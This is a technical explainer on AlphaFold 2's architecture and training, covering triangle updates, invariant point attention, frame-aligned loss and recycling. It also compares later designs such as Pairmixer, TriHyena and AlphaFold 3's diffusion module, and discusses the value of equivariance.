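The triangle design still takes far less computation than attention between all the entries of the table, which would compare each of the 147,456 pairs with every other, or about 22 billion combinations. Allowing an entry to attend only to entries that share a residue with it cuts that number by a factor of 384. AlQuraishi points out in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* that the triangle inequality justifies this restriction, since it relates exactly the pairs that share a residue.

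### Routing information instead of imposing a rule

Neither triangle operation enforces the triangle inequality. Hayduk's code comments describe the multiplicative update as enforcing it, but the formulas don't compare one distance with the sum of two others or correct an entry that violates the inequality. In the example above, the network can still put i and j 20 Å apart. The design only ensures that information from the entries for i and m, and for j and m, reaches the entry for i and j.

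*Match and Correct* (2026) decoded distances from a trained network's pair representation after each layer and measured how far they violated the triangle inequality. The distances became more consistent in two separate episodes over the course of the Evoformer. The violations show that the architecture does not enforce the inequality.

AlQuraishi uses the triangle operations to illustrate his principle that knowledge should shape how information flows through a network. He prefers this to hard constraints, such as his own group's attempt to enforce the triangle inequality mathematically, and even to soft penalties. He thinks most successful deep learning uses knowledge this way. One exception he names is strict equivariance, which guarantees that rotating a network's input rotates its output.

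This approach has the advantage of tolerating uncertainty. An early entry may leave open whether two residues are 6 or 20 Å apart, and a strict rule would apply to a distance the network has not yet determined. But AlQuraishi's evidence for the principle is mainly AlphaFold 2's success. AlphaFold 2 differed from earlier systems in many other ways, so its success doesn't show how well an otherwise identical network with a mathematical constraint would have performed.

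Jumper's team got a more direct comparison between ways of routing information when it deleted the convolutions from the layers that process pairs. Six months to a year into the project, these layers used convolutions alongside attention along rows and columns. Deleting the convolutions without replacing them improved the validation loss, which measures error on proteins held out of training. Jumper says removing parameters does not normally make a network generalise better, and he thinks the convolutions were "probably actively harmful". A convolution mixes neighbouring entries, whereas the other two sides of a triangle can be anywhere in rows i and j. The result fits AlQuraishi's view that the pattern of communication matters. But Jumper is recalling an intermediate architecture, and he gives no figures.

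### Pairmixer: dropping triangle attention

DeepMind's 2021 ablations include a version without triangles, but not one that removes only triangle attention or only triangle multiplication. Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues tested the two operations separately in *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need for Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025). They started from Boltz-1, an open model based on AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 successor to AlphaFold 2. In both Boltz-1 and AlphaFold 3, a stack of blocks called the Pairformer replaces the Evoformer.

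Pairmixer, which replaces the Pairformer, keeps only the two forms of triangle multiplication and a small feed-forward network that processes each entry separately. It omits triangle attention and the sequence updates, which revise a separate vector for each residue. The researchers also removed triangle attention from the short module that processes the alignment, but they did not change the last part of Boltz-1, which produces the coordinates and contains ordinary attention.

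They compared Pairmixer with a retrained Pairformer and with a transformer that updates only the vectors for single residues. The transformer still receives pair features from the alignment module, which bias its attention, whereas SimpleFold, another design from 2025, has no pair representation. The table gives results for the largest versions, with 48 blocks each. An interface counts as acceptable if it scores above 0.23 on DockQ, a measure of how accurately a prediction joins two chains. All scores are for the best of five predictions.

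| Design | lDDT, recent PDB structures | Acceptable interfaces, PDB | Acceptable interfaces, CASP15 | Training (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairformer | 78 | 64% | 64% | 421 |
| Pairmixer | 78 | 63% | 52% | 269 |
| Transformer | 70 | 53% | 34% | 232 |

Pairmixer matches the Pairformer on the larger PDB test set, which has over 500 structures, with about a third less training time. The two models tend to do well and badly on the same proteins, and their lDDT scores differ by less than five points in 89% of cases. On a GH200 graphics processor, Pairmixer takes 21 seconds for an input of 512 tokens (mostly residues), compared with 34 for the Pairformer, and about 250 seconds for 2,048 tokens, compared with 1,000. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues count twice as much work for triangle attention as for triangle multiplication in the part that grows with the cube of the length. Multiplication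 also runs as ordinary matrix products, which graphics processors handle efficiently.

On CASP15, Pairmixer trails the Pairformer on interfaces by 7 to 18 points at every model size. That set has only 14 complexes, and every model size is evaluated on the same 14, so a few proteins may account for the gap. The result is still a reason to be cautious about calling the two designs equivalent for complexes.

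A shorter experiment suggests that triangle attention makes the network learn faster per example without greatly raising its eventual accuracy. When Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues trained a 12-block Pairformer on 3 million examples, it scored 74 lDDT, and removing either triangle attention or triangle multiplication lowered the score to 70. After 6.8 million examples, the full network still scored 74, but Pairmixer had reached 73. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues don't report training a network with attention but no multiplication for the longer period. That network might have caught up too, so their results show that multiplication is enough but leave open whether attention would be as well.

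They also studied why multiplication can replace attention by deleting entries from the sum over third residues in a trained Pairmixer. Accuracy fell quickly when they deleted more than a quarter of the entries at random, but deleting the 75% with the smallest vectors had almost no effect. The network had learned to make most entries small, and so to rely on a few third residues, much as attention does. Many of these residues were far away along the chain, and restricting the sum to third residues within 256 positions substantially reduced accuracy.

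Removing the sequence updates lowered the score by only one point in the short experiment. This may be because of AlphaFold 3's design rather than anything about proteins. As *Two Stages of Folding* explains, Boltz-1's Pairformer passes information from the pair representation to the sequence vectors but never back, so removing the sequence updates cannot affect the pair representation. In AlphaFold 2, the alignment updates the pair representation in every block, so the finding doesn't apply there.

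The transformer's eight-point deficit is strong evidence that processing pairs helps, but it does not isolate the effect of the triangle operations, because the transformer's main stack has no pair updates of any kind. Smaller trials in the same paper come closer to isolating it by keeping the pair representation and replacing triangle multiplication with simpler ways of mixing the pair entries.

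| Mixing method | lDDT | Interfaces with DockQ above 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle multiplication, both forms | 71 | 42% |
| Triangle multiplication, one form | 70 | 35% |
| Averages of each row and column | 69 | 35% |
| Fourier transform along rows and columns | 66 | 34% |

Averaging a row blends its entries, so the network can no longer match the entry for i and m with the one for j and m. Even so, averaging lowers lDDT by only two points. It causes a larger drop in the share of interfaces that meet a stricter standard of accuracy.

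### TriHyena: replacing both operations

Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation triangle attention requires without removing it. *SeedFold* (2025) uses linear attention, an approximation that avoids computing a separate weight for every triple. It modifies the approximation to keep the bias from the third side of the triangle, which it calls essential for geometric reasoning. *Protenix-Mini+* (2025) also uses linear attention, and splits triangle multiplication into blocks. Its formulas imply that triangle attention needs about a quarter of the usual arithmetic for an input of 384 tokens.

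Moradzadeh, Fauber and colleagues (2026), in *Triangles Are All You Need*, go further with TriHyena, an operation that can take the place of either triangle attention or multiplication. They work at the chipmaker NVIDIA and at the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design. Leaving out a final linear layer, the update for i and j is

x(i, j) ⊙ Σₘ h(j − m) ⊙ y(i, m) ⊙ v(m, i)

The vectors x, y and v come from the pair representation. The filter h is learned and depends only on how far apart j and m are in the input sequence. TriHyena uses the two entries that link i and m, one in each direction. Despite the paper's title, it never uses the entry for j and m, and it replaces the remaining side of the triangle with a position along the chain. The sum is a convolution, the kind of operation that Jumper's team removed, but it spans a whole row and multiplies its inputs by gates that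 depend on the protein.

A computer can calculate convolutions with the fast Fourier transform, so the number of operations grows as L² log L for a chain of length L, instead of L³. For 384 residues, L² log₂ L is about 1.3 million, compared with 57 million triples. The actual speed-up is much smaller. In training, across seven types of graphics processor, TriHyena was on average 2.8 times as fast as an optimised version of triangle attention and twice as fast as optimised triangle multiplication. The largest gain was sevenfold, over attention at a length of 2,048. TriHyena typically needed 21% more memory in training than attention and 42% more than multiplication. These tests timed the operations alone, not complete predictions. On NVIDIA's newest chips, computing the convolution directly can even be faster than the Fourier method at lengths up to 2,048, although the number of operations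 then grows as L³ again.

To test accuracy, Moradzadeh and colleagues trained three versions of RosettaFold-3, another model in the style of AlphaFold 3, on about 2.55 million examples each. The versions differed only in the four triangle operations in each block, and all were tested on 1,206 PDB entries. The scores are lDDT. A ligand is a small molecule, such as a drug, that binds to the protein.

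| Operations in each block | Protein chains | Protein–protein interfaces | Protein–ligand interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 multiplication, 2 attention | 64.1 | 29.0 | 42.5 |
| 2 multiplication, 2 TriHyena | 64.4 | 28.8 | 42.5 |
| 4 TriHyena | 62.9 | 25.1 | 38.6 |

Replacing triangle attention causes no measurable drop in scores, which agrees with the Pairmixer results and counts against the claim in *SeedFold* that the attention bias is essential, at least in a network that keeps triangle multiplication. Replacing multiplication as well lowers scores by about one point within chains and about four at interfaces. These differences are larger than the variation between repeated predictions, but each version was trained only once, and the short training left all the scores well below those of a full-scale model.

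The loss at interfaces has several possible explanations. The network may need true triangles to fit chains together. The filter h may also cause the loss, since it relies on positions in the input sequence, and the order in which a user lists two separate chains is arbitrary. Moradzadeh and colleagues raise this possibility, and add that they trained on fragments of 256 tokens but tested on inputs of up to 1,100. They also note that *Protenix-Mini+* reports a loss of accuracy at interfaces. AlphaFold 2 became known for its predictions of single chains, where TriHyena lost little accuracy.

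TriHyena has also replaced all five triangle multiplications in Genie2, a model that generates new protein backbones. With TriHyena, 94% of the backbones passed a test of whether some sequence would fold into them, compared with 91% for the original model, and the variety of shapes was similar. Genie2's task is easier in one respect, because any plausible protein will do, whereas a structure predictor has to find the shape of a particular protein.

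### How specific to proteins the triangles are

The triangle inequality holds for any set of points in space, so the triangle operations contain knowledge of geometry and very little of biology. They may not even be specific to geometry. Moradzadeh and colleagues credit triangle attention to both AlphaFold 2 and edge transformers, which Bergen, O'Donnell and Bahdanau proposed in 2021 to improve systematic generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts.

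Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues tested triangle multiplication on a non-spatial task, in which a network must decide whether any three numbers in a list of 16 add up to a multiple of 64. Ordinary attention, which compares two items at a time, fell behind triangle multiplication as the researchers added training data and layers. In shallow networks, triangle multiplication also beat a form of attention that compares three items at once. The networks had only about 1,000 parameters, so it is unclear how much of this advantage would remain in a large transformer with many layers.

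## How pairs become coordinates, with and without built-in symmetry

The Evoformer passes on one vector for every pair of residues and one for every single residue. The single-residue vectors come from the target protein's own row of the alignment table. Neither set contains coordinates, which AlphaFold 2 produces in its last part, the structure module.

Giving a protein coordinates requires an arbitrary choice of position and orientation. The blog post *AlphaFold 2 & Equivariance* points out that neither choice affects the energy of a protein in solution. AlphaFold 1's network predicted distances, which stay the same when a protein moves or turns, so it did not require this choice. AlphaFold 2 outputs positions directly, so its designers had to handle the symmetry another way.

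### One frame per residue

Three backbone atoms of each residue (a nitrogen, the alpha carbon and a second carbon) form a nearly rigid triangle. The structure module treats this triangle as a solid body and describes it with a frame, T = (R, t), where t is a position and R a rotation. In the notation of Jumper and colleagues, a frame converts a point x from the residue's own coordinates into the coordinates that all residues share:

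T ∘ x = R x + t

The inverse, T⁻¹, converts global coordinates into a residue's local ones. Hayduk describes Tᵢ⁻¹ ∘ tⱼ as the position of residue j "as seen by" residue i. If j lies 5 Å directly above i's triangle, turning the whole protein upside down doesn't change that.

At first, every frame sits at the origin with the same orientation. Jumper calls this a "black hole initialization" in the Machine Learning Street Talk interview, and "the world's least physical structure". The module then revises all the frames together in eight rounds, with the same learned weights each time. A round has two steps:

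1. Invariant point attention (IPA) updates each residue's vector, using the pair representation and the current frames.
2. From each updated vector, the network computes a small rotation and shift, which it applies to that residue's frame.

Small networks then compute the angles of the side chains, and the frames and angles together determine where every atom goes. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, AlQuraishi calls the second step the most important line in the AlphaFold 2 paper. This step derives the structure from one vector per residue, whereas earlier systems derived the coordinates directly from a table of pairs. He suspects that the pair representation acts as a kind of memory for the single vectors, which would otherwise work poorly for residues far apart along the chain.

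### Letting the chain break

These two steps do not keep neighbouring residues joined. In a real protein, a bond links each residue to the next, but Jumper and colleagues report that the structure module frequently breaks this chain while it runs. They call the representation a "residue gas" because the residues move freely.

AlphaFold 1 kept the chain intact and adjusted the angles along it. For a protein of 300 residues, Jumper compares this to controlling a robot arm with 900 joints. Turning one joint by one degree moves an atom 100 Å away by about 1.7 Å, so a correction in one place disturbs everything further along. Moving a loop in the middle of the chain while leaving both ends in place requires many coordinated turns. AlphaFold 2 treats residues as free-floating, so each can move straight to its new position. Jumper says the refinement can therefore finish in perhaps four or eight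 steps, where the jointed chain needed many more.

A similar lever effect can arise in training, because a rotation in an early round also moves everything that later rounds build on it. *Inside AlphaFold2*, another walkthrough of the system, explains that DeepMind made training more stable by stopping the training signal from flowing back through the orientations between rounds.

DeepMind thus left out bond geometry, one of the best-established facts about protein chemistry, to make the optimisation easier, and put it back in two stages. Late in training, an extra penalty discourages impossible bonds. After the prediction, a conventional program adjusts the atoms by gradient descent in Amber, a standard physical model of the forces in molecules, until the bonds are correct. This last adjustment repairs the chemistry of a structure whose shape the network has already determined, and Jumper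 and colleagues found that it does not improve GDT or lDDT.

### Invariant point attention

IPA extends the attention that the Evoformer uses along the rows of the alignment. The weight that residue i gives to residue j is

w(i, j) = softmaxⱼ [ λ ( q(i) · k(j) / √c + b(i, j) − γ Σₚ ‖Tᵢ ∘ qₚ(i) − Tⱼ ∘ kₚ(j)‖² ) ]

The query q, the key k and the bias b from the pair representation play the same role as before, λ is a constant, and the last term is new. For every residue, the network computes several query points qₚ and key points kₚ in the residue's own coordinates, then uses the residue's frame to map them into the shared space. The farther i's query points are from j's key points, the less i attends to j. The network learns γ, the strength of this effect, during training.

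Suppose there is one point of each kind, with γ = 0.1 and λ = 1. A key point 2 Å from the query point lowers the score by 0.4, while one 10 Å away lowers it by 10. Other things being equal, the first residue gets about 15,000 times as much weight as the second. AlQuraishi notes that the term can only reduce attention, which favours residues that are close together. But a query point need not be close to its own residue. He describes an idea he calls highly speculative, in which a residue in an enzyme's active site has query points where its two partner residues should be, so that it attends to them only if they are there.

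Now rotate and shift the whole protein by G = (R, t), which replaces every frame Tᵢ with G ∘ Tᵢ. The difference between two points, and then its length, become

(G ∘ Tᵢ) ∘ q − (G ∘ Tⱼ) ∘ k = R(Tᵢ ∘ q) + t − R(Tⱼ ∘ k) − t = R(Tᵢ ∘ q − Tⱼ ∘ k)

‖R(Tᵢ ∘ q − Tⱼ ∘ k)‖ = ‖Tᵢ ∘ q − Tⱼ ∘ k‖

The shifts cancel, and a rotation does not change a length. Since the other terms contain no coordinates, the attention weights stay the same.

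IPA also passes points from one residue to another and converts them into the receiving residue's own coordinates, so the updated vectors do not depend on G either. The network then computes the correction to each frame in that frame's own coordinates, so if the frames going into a round are rotated by G, the frames coming out are rotated by G too. This property is called equivariance.

IPA uses explicit geometry briefly and then stores the result in ordinary vectors. Many equivariant networks instead keep geometric quantities in every layer, and after CASP14 there was much speculation that AlphaFold 2 did the same. The symmetry applies only to the structure module's own frames. AlphaFold 2's main inputs are sequences, which have no orientation.

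### Frame-aligned point error

DeepMind trained the structure module mainly with a loss called the frame-aligned point error (FAPE). With a star marking the true structure, it is

FAPE = (1/Z) × average over i and j of min( d, ‖Tᵢ⁻¹ ∘ xⱼ − Tᵢ*⁻¹ ∘ xⱼ*‖ )

The calculation lays the predicted structure over the true one so that frame i matches exactly, then measures how far each atom j is from its true position. It repeats this for every frame and averages the errors. The cap d limits the influence of atoms that are very far from their true positions, and Z is a fixed length that sets the scale. *FAFE* (2024), a paper on modelling immune complexes, describes where AlphaFold 2 applies the loss. After each of the eight rounds, the loss compares backbone frames and alpha carbons, which rewards the network for getting the structure right early. After the last round, it covers all the atoms, including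 side chains.

FAPE can detect an error that comparing distances misses. Proteins are chiral, meaning they differ from their mirror images, as a left hand differs from a right. Suppose the three backbone atoms of residue i lie in the plane z = 0, with the alpha carbon at the origin. An atom of another residue belongs at (4, 0, 3), but the network places it at (4, 0, −3) and gets everything else right.

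| | True structure | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the frame of residue i | (4, 0, 3) | (4, 0, −3) |
| Distance to i's alpha carbon | 5 Å | 5 Å |
| Distances to i's other two backbone atoms | – | Same as in the true structure |
| Error after aligning frame i | – | 6 Å |

The prediction is a mirror image of the true structure, reflected in the plane of the triangle. All the distances are correct, so a distance-based loss would be zero and lDDT would not detect the error. In residue i's frame, the four atoms have errors of 0, 0, 0 and 6 Å, which average 1.5 Å. No rotation can correct this, because rotations preserve handedness. Jumper and colleagues describe FAPE as AlphaFold 2's main source of chirality.

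Jumper says that defining a frame for each residue was "almost certainly" more important than IPA, because it let the team write down FAPE, which he calls one of the early breakthroughs. In DeepMind's ablations, removing IPA lowered the score by only about two GDT points, while AlphaFold 2 improved on AlphaFold 1 by roughly 30. Jumper had expected these ablations to stop people from describing AlphaFold 2 as a triumph of equivariance. IPA was his own idea, so he has little reason to play it down, but he gives no comparable figure for FAPE.

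The mathematics offers a reason why the loss could matter more. FAPE is itself unaffected by rotation, because G cancels:

(G ∘ Tᵢ)⁻¹ ∘ (G ∘ xⱼ) = Tᵢ⁻¹ ∘ xⱼ

A network without IPA can therefore output a protein in any orientation without being penalized for it. The ablation surprised AlQuraishi, who had thought that generating a structure in one arbitrary orientation would be too crude to work.

Jumper adds that symmetry under rotating and shifting a whole protein is not very powerful. The alpha carbons of a 384-residue chain have 1,152 coordinates, and the protein's overall position and orientation account for only six. He believes a bigger symmetry in AlphaFold 2 is that it applies the same operations to every residue and uses only relative positions along the chain.

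### AlphaFold 3: raw coordinates and random rotations

Four years later, many of the same researchers removed frames, IPA and equivariance. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) describe a system that predicts complexes of proteins with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. It works on tokens, and *The Illustrated AlphaFold* explains that each token is one amino acid, one building block of DNA or RNA, or a single atom of anything else.

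AlphaFold 3 processes the alignment much less than AlphaFold 2 does. Its alignment module has four blocks, compared with 48 in the Evoformer, and combines information with a weighted average that takes little compute. The network then discards the alignment and keeps only the information that has passed into the pair representation. The Pairformer, which replaces the Evoformer, has 48 blocks and keeps the triangle operations almost unchanged.

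Jumper says that experiments on AlphaFold 2 suggested this change. The team had converted the output of each Evoformer block into a structure and saw that after the first few blocks the network was mostly improving geometry. Cutting back the alignment processing then improved accuracy. The system still relies on alignments, however. Abramson and colleagues find that its accuracy on single chains depends on alignment depth much as it does in AlphaFold-Multimer, DeepMind's extension of AlphaFold 2 to protein complexes.

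A diffusion module replaces the structure module. Diffusion is the technique behind many image generators, and here it works as follows.

1. In training, the software takes the true coordinates of all the atoms, rotates and shifts the whole complex at random, and adds random noise to each position.
2. The module receives the noisy coordinates along with the Pairformer's output, and learns to predict the true coordinates.
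3. To make a prediction, the module starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps.

The task is mainly to restore bond lengths and angles when there is little noise, and to work out the overall arrangement when there is a lot. Training uses 48 noisy copies of each example for every run of the much larger Pairformer, so the extra copies add little computation.

The diffusion module uses ordinary attention on raw coordinates. Its architecture is not equivariant, so it has to learn the symmetry from randomly rotated training examples. DeepMind still supplies the knowledge that a protein's orientation is arbitrary, but now does so through a few lines of code in the training procedure instead of through the architecture.

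### Why DeepMind dropped the frames

The main reason was generality. Frames and side-chain angles suit amino acids, but a drug molecule has no backbone, and Abramson and colleagues write that extending the scheme to arbitrary molecules would have made it much more complex. They had also seen that removing most of the complexity from AlphaFold 2's structure module had only a modest effect on accuracy.

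Diffusion also made the penalties for impossible bonds unnecessary. AlphaFold 2 needed carefully tuned penalties partly because it was trained to output a single best answer. If a group of atoms could be in either of two places, a network trained this way tends to put it in between, which may give the lowest expected error but distort the bonds. A diffusion model learns to produce one plausible answer at a time, with sharp local detail even where the overall position is uncertain. The training curves suggest that bond geometry is easy to learn from data. Accuracy within single chains and molecules reached 97% of its maximum in the first 20,000 training steps, whereas accuracy at protein–protein interfaces took about 60,000.

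Jumper warns against reading too much into the word "diffusion". An image generator starts with vague blobs that become recognisable objects in later steps. AlphaFold 3 would have to determine the large-scale arrangement first, at the highest noise, which is the hardest part of the problem. He thinks the Pairformer and the first pass through the diffusion module mostly determine this arrangement, and the remaining steps fill in details. On this account, AlphaFold 3 replaced a specialised finishing stage with a more general one and kept the specialised network that determines the structure.

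### Accuracy and errors

AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than specialised competitors in all but one of the categories that Abramson and colleagues tested. On 428 complexes of proteins with small molecules, it placed the molecule within 2 Å of its true position far more often than Vina, a standard docking program, although only Vina received the experimentally solved protein structure. It also beat AlphaFold-Multimer on protein–protein interfaces, on antibodies binding to their targets, and on single protein chains. For RNA, it scored higher than the best automated entry at CASP15 but lower than a group that used human experts.

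The comparison with AlphaFold-Multimer shows that a system can drop equivariance and still improve. DeepMind also changed the main network, the training data and the training procedure, so the comparison does not show that dropping equivariance caused the improvement.

AlphaFold 3 makes some errors that AlphaFold 2's design largely prevented.

- **Wrong handedness.** In the small-molecule test, 4.4% of predictions had a chirality error, even though the network receives a reference structure of each molecule with the correct handedness, and the ranking of its predictions penalises such errors. For one sugar bound to a bacterial enzyme, it predicted the alpha form instead of the beta form.
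- **Overlapping atoms.** Some predictions put atoms on top of one another, and in extreme cases whole copies of a protein overlap. Penalising this in the ranking removes most cases. Nearly all that remain are complexes of protein with DNA or RNA that have over 2,000 residues and over 100 nucleotides.
- **Invented structure.** Many proteins contain disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 usually draws these as long, loose ribbons, whereas AlphaFold 3 can fill them with compact structure that looks plausible but does not exist. It normally marks such regions as very low in confidence.

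DeepMind greatly reduced the invented structure by adding AlphaFold-Multimer's predictions to the training data, so that AlphaFold 3 would learn to imitate their ribbons. AlphaFold 3 therefore learned partly from the output of a system with frames and IPA, so some of the benefit of the older design may have reached it through the data.

None of these errors is clearly due to the lack of equivariance. Abramson and colleagues attribute the invented structure to the generative method. An equivariant network can produce a molecule of either handedness, because equivariance to rotation only requires that the output turn with the input. AlphaFold 2 avoided chirality errors in its amino acids by assembling them from rigid pieces, and it could not predict drug molecules at all. AlphaFold 3's diffusion also fails to produce a realistic range of shapes, which one might expect from a generative model.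 The protein cereblon is open on its own and closes when certain molecules bind to it, but all ten samples that Abramson and colleagues show for the unbound protein are closed.

### Models that work without equivariance

In support of their decision, Abramson and colleagues cite *Swallowing the Bitter Pill* (Wang, Elhag and colleagues, 2023), a study of much smaller molecules. It predicts conformers, the different shapes that a molecule takes when its bonds rotate. Earlier methods used equivariant networks or modelled the bond angles explicitly. Some found the rotatable bonds with hand-written rules, which can fail on complex molecules. Wang and colleagues trained a diffusion model on raw atom positions with a general-purpose transformer. It outperformed the earlier methods, and its lead grew as they made the model larger. They suggest this may be a "bitter lesson" moment for the field.

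They argue that a molecule's internal shape carries far more information than its orientation, so a network gains little from having the symmetry built in, and that networks without such constraints may be easier to train. But the published methods they compared their model with differed from it in many ways besides equivariance. Their network also receives the molecule's bonds as input, so it does not have to infer the molecule's chemistry from scratch.

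*Flow Autoencoders are Effective Protein Tokenizers* (Dilip, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for proteins. It introduces Kanzi, which compresses a protein's structure into a string of symbols that a language model can process, then reconstructs the structure from those symbols. Other such systems generally follow AlphaFold 2 in using invariant attention and losses such as FAPE, while Kanzi uses standard attention, raw coordinates, random rotations and a single diffusion-style loss. Its reconstructions rival those of the tokenizer in ESM3, a large protein model, though Kanzi has about a twentieth of that tokenizer's parameters and was trained on about a four-hundredth as many structures.

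Dilip and colleagues also varied Kanzi's design and found that an invariant encoder worked poorly with a non-invariant decoder. A likely reason is that the invariant encoder discards the protein's orientation, so the decoder has no information from which to recover it. Partial symmetry can therefore be worse than none, and an experiment that swaps a single component may make either approach look bad. However, Kanzi's result depends on AlphaFold 2, because its roughly 499,000 training structures are AlphaFold 2's predictions, which are more plentiful than experimental structures.

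### A controlled test at different scales

A fairer comparison requires two networks that are alike except for equivariance. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, made one at Qualcomm, using simulations of three to ten solid objects that fall and collide. From the positions of the objects at two moments, a network has to predict their positions at a third. The researchers trained a standard transformer and an equivariant one of similar layout, with computing budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations and practically unlimited data. For a budget of C operations, the lowest achievable errors followed these curves:

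Standard: 1.03 / C^0.268

Equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant network had about half the error at every compute budget. By the first formula, the standard network would need about 13 times as much computation to match it. The ratio of the errors on the curves falls from 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest, but the exponents are too uncertain to tell whether the gap is closing. Built-in symmetry kept helping over this range, contrary to the common expectation that it stops helping once data and computation are plentiful. Large language models use about a million times more computation than the largest run in the study, and Brehmer and colleagues make no claim about that scale.

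They also fixed the compute budget at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the amount of data. With few examples, the equivariant network far outperformed a standard one trained without rotated examples. Adding randomly rotated and shifted copies closed this gap when the standard network trained on the data thousands of times. When it trained on each example only once, the copies made no difference, and the equivariant network still performed better.

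AlphaFold 2 falls between these extremes. It trained on about 10 million samples drawn from some 100,000 unique proteins with known structures and up to 350,000 with predicted structures, so a typical protein appeared a few dozen times at most. The experiment therefore gives reason to expect that equivariance helps AlphaFold 2, but it doesn't show how much.

The measured advantage also depends on how one measures computation. Brehmer and colleagues count theoretical arithmetic operations, but their equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently. It could take as much as ten times longer to train than a standard network with the same theoretical count, which could cancel most of a thirteenfold advantage. Better software might narrow the difference. Until it does, a laboratory with a fixed number of processors could reasonably choose the standard network and train it on rotated examples.

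Both networks in this test also had a specialised output, a rotation and a shift for each object, which keeps the objects rigid. In early trials, this worked substantially better than predicting the objects' corners directly. The factor of two is therefore the gain from adding equivariance to networks that already kept objects rigid. The rotations and shifts resemble AlphaFold 2's frames, and the improvement from using them fits Jumper's view that the frames were the more valuable idea.

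## How the system learned from few structures, and how much data its design was worth

AlphaFold 2 had few experimental structures to learn from by the standards of deep learning. DeepMind made up for this partly through the architecture and partly through a training procedure that gets many examples out of each structure. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues later retrained the network on far fewer structures in *OpenFold* (2024). In the Machine Learning Street Talk interview, Jumper cites their results as evidence that the ideas in AlphaFold 2 were worth "a clean 100 x in data".

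### Crops and side tasks

Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 on structures that the PDB released up to 30 April 2018. For each training example, the software picks a protein chain and cuts out a random stretch of 256 residues, called a crop. Chains whose sequences are at least 40% identical form a cluster, and the software picks each chain with a probability inversely proportional to the size of its cluster. A cluster of 200 chains therefore comes up as often as a cluster of one.

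Cropping saves computation, because a chain of 1,000 residues has about 60 times as many triples for the triangle operations as a crop of 256. Cropping also varies the examples, since a chain of 500 residues contains 245 different stretches of 256. These overlap heavily and are much less useful than 245 separate proteins, but they make it harder for the network to memorise a structure. However, a crop can leave out residues that touch the ones it keeps. After about 10 million examples, DeepMind fine-tuned the network on crops of 384 residues with larger alignments. When Ahdritz and colleagues repeated this stage, it improved overall accuracy only modestly and mainly removed impossible bonds and colliding atoms.

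Each crop trains the network on several tasks. Besides predicting the structure, the network predicts which range the distance between each pair of residues falls in, fills in hidden entries of the alignment, places the side chains and estimates its own lDDT score at each residue. A crop of 256 residues has 32,640 pairs, so the distance task alone provides tens of thousands of targets, though they are far from independent. Losses computed after each round of the structure module add more targets.

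AlphaFold 1 already used several of these methods. Senior and colleagues trained it on randomly placed crops of the distance table, which they say turns one protein into many thousands of different examples. They also randomly left out half of each alignment, added noise to the atomic coordinates, and had the network predict which residues lie on the protein's surface. Therefore, cropping and side tasks in themselves can't explain the improvement between 2018 and 2020.

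### Recycling

AlphaFold 2 introduced recycling, in which the network processes a protein, then runs again with its own output as an extra input. Four passes through the 48 Evoformer blocks give the depth of a 192-block network with the parameters of a 48-block one. Training uses a random number of passes and computes weight updates from the last pass only, so recycling adds little training time.

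In the interview, Jumper gives two reasons for running the same layers again. A network with a fixed number of layers has to produce an answer after the same number of steps however hard the protein is, and adding layers would have needed more memory than the team's processors had.

Some proteins need the network's depth. DeepMind extracted a structure from each Evoformer block, and these structures show that the network reached the final shape of LmrP, a protein of 408 residues, within the first few blocks. ORF8, the coronavirus protein that needed manual help at CASP14, has only 106 residues, but the network rearranged its parts through nearly the full depth before reaching a final structure.

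Recycling includes no knowledge of proteins, and Jumper and colleagues relate it to earlier methods in computer vision. Jumper still thinks it suits the problem, because anyone building an intricate geometric object would expect to work in repeated steps. He believes the network was learning to refine its answer step by step even without recycling, and that recycling helped it do so.

### Self-distillation

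DeepMind also trained AlphaFold 2 on structures that no experimenter had determined, in three steps:

1. It trained an initial network on the PDB alone.
2. This network predicted structures for 355,993 sequences from Uniclust30, using their full alignments, and DeepMind kept the confident predictions.
3. It trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from these predictions and 25% from the PDB.

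The new network can learn from the old network's predictions because it has to reach the same structure from less evidence. It receives only a crop of the protein and a random part of the alignment. The confidence filter removes many of the old network's mistakes, but the new network will still learn any that the old one predicted with high confidence. The method closely resembles noisy-student training, which researchers developed for image recognition.

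Self-distillation also reduces repetition. Training on the PDB alone would use each protein about 100 times on average, compared with about 25 times under the 75–25 split.

The choice of sequences matters too. In *OpenProteinSet*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2023) rebuilt DeepMind's unreleased training data as closely as they could. They kept only sequences of 200 to 1,024 residues whose alignments contained at least 200 sequences. Co-evolution gives strong evidence about the structures of these proteins. Self-distillation thus converts evolutionary data into additional training structures, which works only because the initial network already predicts such proteins well.

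Jumper and colleagues report that the network reaches high accuracy on PDB data alone, and that recycling and self-distillation each improve it considerably.

### General techniques and knowledge of proteins

Most of the training procedure consists of general techniques adapted to proteins.

| Choice | General technique | What is specific to proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops | Common in image recognition | Very little |
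| Recycling | Related to methods in computer vision | Nothing |
| Self-distillation | Noisy-student training | Thinning the alignment to make the task harder |
| Hidden residues | Masking, from the language model BERT | Applying it to an alignment |
| Side predictions | Training one network on several tasks | The targets, such as distances and side chains |
| Balanced sampling | Showing common types of example less often | Grouping chains by sequence identity |
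| Violation penalty | Adding a penalty to the loss | Known bond lengths and atom sizes |

The penalty in the last row draws on the most knowledge about proteins, and DeepMind used it only for fine-tuning. So if training accounts for much of AlphaFold 2's data efficiency, some of the credit belongs to methods that a researcher outside biology could have developed.

Jumper's Nobel lecture suggests a similar mixture. It lists nine further ideas that he had no time to describe, under the heading "Which parts mattered? All of it" (Jumper, 2024). Recycling, gated updates and initial weight values are general, while metagenomic data, template inputs and violation penalties are specific to proteins. The list gives no measurements, so it can't show which group contributed more.

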